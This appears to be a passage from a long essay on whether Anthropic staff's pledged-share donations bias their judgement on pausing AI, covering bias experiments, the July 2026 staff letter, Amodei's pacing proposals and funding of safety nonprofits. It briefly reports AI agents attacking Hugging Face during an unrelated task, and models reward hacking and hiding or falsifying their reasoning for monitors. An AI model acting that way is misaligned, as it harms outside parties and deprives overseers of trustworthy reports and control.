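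The company's apparent motive may matter as well. In an experiment with an Italian firm, donations used to get more work out of people backfired compared with donations without that purpose. The effect was strongest among workers who did not care about the cause and saw the donations mainly as a sign of what the firm was like. Anthropic's match may therefore inspire less loyalty in staff who see it as a recruiting device than in staff who think the company means well.

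### Judging evidence with money at stake

Pressing keys reveals how much people want an outcome, but an employee who assesses a model has to decide what is true.

In experiments in the 1990s, the economists Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein and their colleagues showed that a financial stake can easily bias people who are trying to be accurate. Pairs of students, one playing the plaintiff and the other the defendant, read the same documents from a lawsuit over a motorcycle accident. Each student privately predicted what a judge had awarded, with a bonus for accuracy, and the pair then bargained over a settlement with real money. Despite the bonus, plaintiffs predicted much higher awards than defendants did. The gap shrank when students learned their side only after reading the documents.

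Anthropic's staff know which side they are on before they read any evidence about a model's safety, so the experiment supports worries about bias in people who mean to be fair. But the students' own money was at stake, so the experiment doesn't show whether a gain for malaria programmes would distort their predictions as much. If it would, a matched pledge could leave an evaluator more biased than before. If people distort evidence mainly for their own gain, giving shares away should reduce the bias.

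People can also protect a comfortable belief by avoiding information that might contradict it. Schwartz and colleagues describe experiments in which many participants chose not to learn how their decisions would affect someone else, although the information was free. When participants had to see it, most acted generously. In another experiment, many people who would have shared 30% of a sum with a stranger preferred to pay 10% of it to leave the game, which left the stranger with nothing.

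These participants were willing to be generous, but they used any excuse not to be. An employee might do something similar by never asking for the test most likely to delay a release. People's wish to keep money explains this behavior better than their wish to give it, so it favors the view that a smaller personal stake would improve decisions. It also suggests a remedy unrelated to equity, which is to require certain tests so that nobody has to ask for them.

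### Good deeds as a licence

Giving might also make people behave worse afterwards. Psychologists call this moral licensing, where a good deed makes a person feel sure they are decent and therefore entitled to be less careful.

Collins, in *Incentives*, describes a field experiment by the economist John List in which workers could cheat the firm that hired them. Cheating was most common when the firm presented its charitable giving as done on the workers' behalf. Anthropic's match fits that description closely, since the company gives away shares in the name of its employees' generosity.

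The cheating in that experiment hurt the employer, but moral licensing would work differently in a dispute over a pause. A researcher who had pledged half a fortune might feel that nobody could accuse them of greed, and so check less carefully whether they were being greedy about the other half. None of the three views about pledges accounts for this effect, which would make giving harmful even for a donor whose charitable stake was zero.

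The effect may depend on how much a person gives up to do the good deed. According to UK Fundraising, Imas also presented research in which easy good deeds gave people a licence to do less later. An employee who gives away $4.15 million has made a real sacrifice, so they may be less prone to this than someone who gives a few shares to get the match. A founder's gift is harder to classify, because a founder can give away $16 billion and still live just as comfortably.

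Moral licensing is one of the less well-supported findings in this field. Some attempts to repeat well-known experiments with more participants have found no effect. The possibility of moral licensing is still a reason for donors to be careful, but it is a weak basis for predicting what they will do.

### From a few dollars to a fortune

The sums in these experiments were small. A typical worker in the better-paid Red Cross group raised about $1.92 for the charity, and the largest donation in the shock experiment was $20. Anthropic's founders have pledged an average of $16 billion each. Few people would think about whether the Red Cross gets 19 cents or $1.92, but most would notice the difference between $1.6 billion and $16 billion.

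Larger sums could therefore make donors care more about the amount, or less if the satisfaction of giving levels off as gifts grow. Carpenter's results and the Southampton students' choices suggest that it does level off, but both involved sums far smaller than the value of an employee's equity.

The participants also differed from the people who will make decisions about AI. Most were students or online workers doing routine tasks for an hour or less, with no expertise to defend or colleagues to disappoint. Collins notes a lack of evidence on whether the high stakes of corporate decisions reduce people's biases. The chief executives Yermack studied are closer to Anthropic's founders in wealth, and they apparently timed some gifts to their own foundations to get larger tax deductions. Their behaviour suggests that people can give millions away and still look after their own interests, but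 it does not show how they judge a danger to others.

Anthropic could learn more from its own staff. People who joined in late 2024 have the earlier terms for the match, while those who joined in early 2025 have the later ones. The two groups probably differ little in other ways. For a grant of 100 shares and the maximum pledge, their interests in the share price are

50 + 200a and 75 + 50a

where a is the altruistic weight. These are equal when a is one sixth. Above that weight, the people who joined earlier have the larger stake, and below it the smaller one.

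The company could anonymously survey staff who pledged under the earlier, more generous match and those who pledged under the later, smaller one, asking both groups to assess the same evidence about a model's safety. If the earlier group was consistently more confident that the model was safe, money for charity would seem to be influencing their judgement. If it was less confident, the shares that people keep would seem to matter more. The comparison should include staff who never pledged, because the two matches may have attracted different kinds of people. It could still miss a small bias, since each group might contain only a few hundred people, many without expertise in safety.

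## What pledging staff and the groups they fund have done about slowing AI

Until Anthropic runs such a survey, outsiders can only judge by what its people say and do in public, much of which has favoured slowing AI. On 4 June 2026, Anthropic became the first leading AI company to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Hundreds of its staff signed a letter on the subject in July, and its chief executive later proposed laws that could delay the company's own models. Some of these positions would cost shareholders and charities a great deal. Others would cost them almost nothing, so they are weak evidence of how money affects the people who hold them.

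### Who signed the July letter

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then become too fast for anyone to control the results. Because competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, they asked the US government to support international work on the technology and institutions that would let the world "deliberately pace" automated AI research. Nolan (2026) reported more than 1,200 signatories within a day, and Fortune (2026) reported more than 1,300 in September.

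Anthropic's staff supplied nearly half the signatures. *Pacing the Frontier*, a copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) posted on the first day, has 533 signatures from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, Mowshowitz reports slightly later counts by Andrew Trask, who compared them with each company's number of employees on LinkedIn.

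| Company | Signatures | Employees on LinkedIn | Share who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

Anthropic employees were about three times as likely to sign as employees of OpenAI, which has announced no match like Anthropic's generous one. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a charitable stake makes people hostile to any talk of slowing down. But Anthropic has always attracted people who worry about AI, and many of them would have signed even if they had owned no shares.

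Alphabet earns most of its money from advertising, so a pause would threaten Google employees' wealth less than that of people at Anthropic or OpenAI. If money had largely decided who signed, Google's employees should have been the most willing to sign, but they signed least. Beliefs about AI, or the mood inside each company, probably mattered more than money.

The list shows where signatories work but not whether they have pledged shares. If all the Anthropic signatories were among the half of its staff who take part in the matching programme, about 20% of participants signed. The total would be the same if none of the signatories took part. Anthropic could check the names against its pledge records, although nearly a quarter of all first-day signatories were anonymous.

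At least four of Anthropic's seven founders signed: Dario Amodei, Jared Kaplan, Jack Clark and Chris Olah. So did Carlsmith, who had provisionally decided to accept equity, and Jacob Coxon, who later resigned before any of his equity had vested. People with stakes ranging from almost nothing to billions of dollars could all support the statement, partly because it required so little of them. Mowshowitz points out that they wanted the government to prepare for a slowdown, not to start one. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement, so their employees could sign it without defying their employer.

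Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, thought the signatories were still understating the danger. He argued that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or an overwhelming chance of collapse, the authorities would close it at once.

Some signatories went further in their own comments. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world might soon urgently want an internationally coordinated slowdown or an indefinite ban on AI development. Leo Gao, also of OpenAI, wrote that survival required companies to slow down together. OpenAI does not match gifts of shares, so people at AI companies can evidently take a strong position against racing without a programme like Anthropic's.

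### Amodei's case for a slower pace

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies should improve their models more slowly. He thought calls for a pause had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or loss of control. He had since become alarmed because AI had begun to speed up its own development and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face while working on an unrelated task. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet. He wrote that an extra year or two for safety research could greatly reduce the risk.

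Amodei proposed three steps. First, AI companies would let outside evaluators work inside them with the same access as employees. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments. Third, those governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Amodei added that pacing "does not mean halting model training".

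In his November essay, Amodei still called a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he believes companies can build it safely. But he was more specific about the law he wanted Congress to pass, which would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators as well as the waiting period of 60 to 90 days. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0*, explains that companies would have to assess a model when they started training it or using it internally, and that the government could block a training run as well as a release. Parekh thinks this comes close to requiring a licence to train.

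That power could cost Anthropic's shareholders much more than the waiting period. An agency that used it repeatedly could bring about something like the indefinite halt, which would most reduce the share price and donors' giving budgets. A founder who mainly wanted to protect the value of pledged shares would have little reason to suggest giving an agency that power.

Other parts of the plan would hurt shareholders less. Amodei wrote in September that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Charities would also lose far less money if all the companies stopped together than if Anthropic stopped alone. His support for rules that bind everyone therefore doesn't show how he would react if safety required Anthropic to fall behind its rivals.

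The steps Anthropic has taken alone are a better test. The company postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, and Parekh reports that it already waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. Both steps are real but small. By the earlier formula, delaying all future profits by 14 days would lower the company's value by about 0.4%.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to list its shares while its chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned of the dangers of commercial competition. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf added that Amodei was "not concerned enough to delay the Anthropic IPO". This is a fair point about priorities, but it doesn't show whether the motives behind them were private or charitable. A founder who wanted to buy bed nets as soon as possible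 would also have wanted the listing to go ahead, because it would let charities sell donated shares sooner.

Karpf also compared Amodei's embedded evaluators with bank supervisors, who get results only because the government can punish banks that ignore them. Amodei's November proposals partly address this objection by giving regulators the power to block a model.

OpenAI changed course at about the same time. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in early September that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", and the company paused parts of its frontier development after the Hugging Face attack, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Parekh reports that OpenAI later disclosed that it had paused training its most capable models in September. Berkowitz (2026)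 reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the other leading laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of Amodei publishing his first essay.

OpenAI, which has no comparable donation match, slowed itself at least as visibly as Anthropic did. Staff at both companies had seen the same attack and the same acceleration in AI research, which explain the change better than the companies' different charity arrangements do. The companies still disagree about enforcement. Parekh notes that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its co-founder Greg Brockman called in November for shared limits on how capable AI may become, but specified no government role or penalty.

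### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company shapes rules to protect itself from competition. He argued that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, especially if they sell a single family of models, but that businesses building many small custom models could not (quoted in VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*).

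Sacks had made a narrower complaint in October about a safety bill that he said Anthropic had written. The bill would have classified any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations as a frontier system. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes him saying some of the ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies". A fixed threshold covers more and more companies as computing gets cheaper, so his objection has some merit. Lawmakers could address much of it by raising the threshold over time.

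VandeHei and Allen themselves reply that safety advocates have long worried about small models too, particularly those that anyone can download and strip of their safeguards. Amodei had acknowledged in September that Anthropic is accused of regulatory capture for supporting regulation, and he presented that support as part of an effort to put "prudence over profit".

The details of Amodei's plan also don't fully fit the charge. A company seeking protection would usually want one federal law that overrides stricter state laws and shields it from lawsuits. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei asking that states be free to go further in most areas and that obeying the new law not protect companies from liability. Amodei also prefers limits based on a model's capabilities over limits on computing power. Capability-based limits would normally affect the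 companies with the most capable models first, including Anthropic.

If Sacks is right, though, pledged shares could give people a reason to support some kinds of slowdown. Suppose a law delayed Anthropic's profits enough to cut the company's value by 2%, but kept out competitors who would otherwise have taken business worth 5%. The shares would rise by about 3%, and the 3 billion shares promised to charity would gain about $7 billion at the offer price. A donor who campaigned for this law might care about safety, but the campaign would not prove that the donor was willing to lose money for safety.

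Saunders (2026), in *AIPolitics 29*, quotes Sacks as answering Amodei in September by telling the leading laboratories to go ahead and slow down, since they did not need anyone's permission. That answer ignores the business a company would lose by stopping alone, but a company's decision on whether to slow down would reveal the most about its leaders' priorities.

### The weakened promise to stop alone

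In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safety measures could handle. Critics complained that a major revision, announced on 24 February 2026, dropped what many people had understood as a commitment to pause. The new version kept a narrower promise to delay development if Anthropic had a significant lead over its rivals and could not show that the risks were under control. Anthropic argued that if it held back alone, less responsible companies would take the lead.

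This change helped both shareholders and donors by removing the promise that would have cost them the most money. It came in the same month as the staff tender offer, but the timing is weak evidence of a financial motive. Competition had also become fiercer, and many people without shares believe that a pause by one company would achieve little. Still, pledging most of their equity did not make the founders keep the earlier promise.

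According to Transformer, Holden Karnofsky led the work on the new policy. When he moved to the Carnegie Endowment in 2024, he disclosed that his marriage gave him a financial interest in both OpenAI and Anthropic. He said then that the world would pause AI development if it were up to him, and that he tried hard to make sure the people he dealt with knew this. He also believed that nearly everything he advocated would, if it had any effect, lower the value of the household's equity, though he did not expect this to reassure everyone.

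Less than two years later, Karnofsky was arguing for approaches that help companies do more to reduce risk without slowing them down. The two positions are compatible, since someone can want the whole world to pause and still think it pointless for one company to stop. But his earlier claim that his advice tended to reduce the value of the equity is hard to apply to the 2026 revision, which relaxed the company's obligations. The revision would have benefited his household and the causes his wife's pledge is meant to fund.

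Some employees now want to go much further than the company's policy. More than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies told Mills (2026), for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, that many employees no longer believe their companies' strongest internal models can be safely released. The models have become better at cheating to earn rewards in training, and the most advanced ones sometimes hide their reasoning or invent a harmless account of it for the people monitoring them. Some insiders expect researchers to solve these problems, while others want the companies to stop training new models entirely.

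An Anthropic spokesperson replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe and that the company "may slow down or hold back even when it costs us". VandeHei and Allen report that Amodei confirmed part of the story in his November essay, where he wrote that Anthropic had also pushed back its release schedule.

These accounts show that people can own valuable shares and still want to stop. They came out five days after Anthropic began trading, when the lockup kept most staff from selling. But "many" could mean fifty people or two thousand, and the sources spoke anonymously, so they may not be typical. Mills does not say how many of them worked at each company or whether any had pledged shares.

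Several employees also told Mills that they feared executives would choose profit over safety. If any of them worked at Anthropic, they had this fear despite the founders' pledge. Founders may gain less credibility from a promise they can revoke than they could from a completed gift.

### Whether safety groups can afford to back a pause

Staff may influence the debate over slowing AI as much through the groups they fund as through their own opinions. Nonprofits test AI models, propose regulations and campaign for or against them. Some may soon depend on Anthropic shares for much of their income.

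One critic within effective altruism has described this as a loop that nobody designed. The movement identified AI safety as an important cause, so its followers joined AI companies. Some of those companies became enormously valuable, and their staff will give part of the money to organisations meant to watch over the companies. Donors can affect these groups' work without threatening them, because donors prefer groups whose views resemble their own. Groups that help Anthropic build AI more safely therefore grow faster than groups that want it to stop. In the critic's view, a funder has captured a group once the group could no longer afford to publish a finding that would badly hurt the funder, even if it has never had such a finding.

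A pause could also reduce a group's income directly. Suppose a research institute expects 40% of its budget to come from Anthropic shares that its donors have not yet sold. If a pause cut the share price by 30%, the institute would lose 12% of its budget, even if every donor still approved of its work. Its director would have a reason to hope a pause was unnecessary, much as an employee with pledged shares does.

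Groups that campaign for a pause expect to receive little of the money. In a discussion of the coming listing, one person in the movement said it probably would not help anyone who thinks the campaign group PauseAI is a good cause. Transformer also considers PauseAI, MIRI and Evitable unlikely to receive much. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has accused the funder Coefficient Giving of refusing to support her organisation "because they serve Anthropic's interests".

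A refusal is weak evidence for that accusation, because funders turn down most applicants and may doubt that protests work. Transformer also expects Anthropic's donors to avoid groups at the other extreme that want less regulation, such as the Abundance Institute. Transformer gets most of its own money from Coefficient Giving, as it disclosed in the article that printed Elmore's accusation, so at least one recipient has published a serious charge against its main funder.

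Political spending is more encouraging. By March 2026, Anthropic's employees had given $401,250 to the campaigns of four politicians, including Alex Bores and Scott Wiener, who support AI safety regulation. They used their own money and could not get matching shares for these gifts, because American charities may not fund candidates. The company has given $40 million to Public First Action, which promotes AI safeguards. Anthropic (2026) says the group cannot use the money to influence elections, and that governments should "have a way to slow or block the deployment" of models that pose a serious risk of catastrophe.

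Defenders of the donors argue that a community can fund work it believes in without corrupting that work. Anthropic employs thousands of people who disagree with one another, and some of them may fund its critics, just as drug company employees sometimes give to groups that criticise their industry. The philosopher Leif Wenar told Transformer that he would be very enthusiastic if staff spent their money improving their own industry, which they understand better than outsiders do. He also thought safety groups would struggle to resist commercial pressure unless someone held the whole industry to account.

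This defence is partly plausible because Anthropic officially wants a coordinated slowdown. A donor who pays for research on how countries might verify one won't upset anybody at work. Groups that want Anthropic to stop on its own, or want a ban with no end date, have the most to fear, and their proposals would also do the most harm to the share price.

### Keeping donors apart from reviewers

The danger is greatest for groups that inspect Anthropic. Under the revised policy, Anthropic recommends that the leading companies have independent bodies review their safety claims, and requires that these reviewers have no financial interest in Anthropic. But Karnofsky observed that many Anthropic employees share social circles with the safety researchers and "could be a major source of donations" for the nonprofits most likely to do the reviews. A nonprofit that owned no Anthropic shares might meet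 a narrow reading of the requirement while relying on donations from Anthropic's staff to pay its salaries.

The groups themselves have very different rules, as Transformer found.

| Organisation | Policy on money from AI companies and their staff |
|---|---|
| METR, which tests AI models | Refuses money from AI companies, their executives and people it works with directly on major risk decisions |
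| Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress | Accepts money from large AI companies |
| Center for AI Safety, FAR AI, MIRI | No published policy on gifts from staff |
| Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which publishes Transformer | Refuses money from the leading companies and personal gifts from their employees |

METR's rule matters most now, because Amodei named METR as an example of the evaluators he wants inside AI companies. The written rule would still allow a gift from an Anthropic engineer who has nothing to do with METR's work. METR told Transformer that it is usually much stricter in practice and has turned down donations to protect its impartiality, but outsiders can't easily check this because the stricter practice is unwritten.

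Someone in the same movement suggested a firewall between funders with ties to Anthropic and the people who choose the grants. For example, donors could put their money into a common fund and leave the decisions to staff who own no AI shares. A donor then couldn't punish a particular group for a hostile report, but the fund's managers could still worry about next year's donations. They could reduce that problem by selling donated shares at once and promising grants several years ahead, so that recipients would know their income before publishing anything awkward.

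The person who proposed the firewall also worried that policymakers might discount even an honest group's advice, or that OpenAI might dismiss its criticism as a favour to a competitor. A firewall helps with this only if outsiders know about it and trust it. Money from other funders would help more, and Coefficient Giving itself has called for more of them, acknowledging that it provides a large share of the money for AI safety.

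### What sponsorship does to medical research

The best evidence on whether funding changes what researchers conclude comes from medicine. In a 2017 review for Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence, Andreas Lundh and colleagues combined 75 papers that compared drug and device studies sponsored by the manufacturer with studies that were not. Sponsored studies were 27% more likely to find that the treatment worked, so if 50 of 100 independent studies found that a drug worked, about 64 of 100 sponsored ones would. Sponsored studies were also 34% more likely to reach a favourable conclusion.

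Standard checks for flaws in a study's design did not explain the difference. Sponsors may get better results by choosing what to study, for instance by testing a new drug against a weak alternative, and by publishing selectively. An AI safety group could have a similar problem, without falsifying anything, if it studied how to make the next model safer but never asked whether Anthropic should build it.

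The comparison with drug companies probably exaggerates the danger in one way, because a drug company often designs the study it pays for, while an employee who gives to a charity usually has no say in its research. It may also understate the danger, because later trials and patients' experience can expose a useless drug, but nobody can check a forecast of catastrophe that way before it is too late to matter.

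The critic who described the loop says that if the worry is justified, money from Anthropic shares should supply more than 40% of the funding for AI safety nonprofits within five years, and groups that have recommended binding limits on frontier AI should have grown more slowly than the rest. The critic would admit being wrong if more than half of the nonprofits' funding came from outside the industry and their findings had led to binding limits on Anthropic.

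The second prediction has become less useful since Amodei began asking for binding limits himself, because a group can now recommend them and still agree with its donors' employer. It would be better to compare groups that criticise Anthropic by name, or say it should stop even if its rivals don't, with groups that ask only for rules binding every company.
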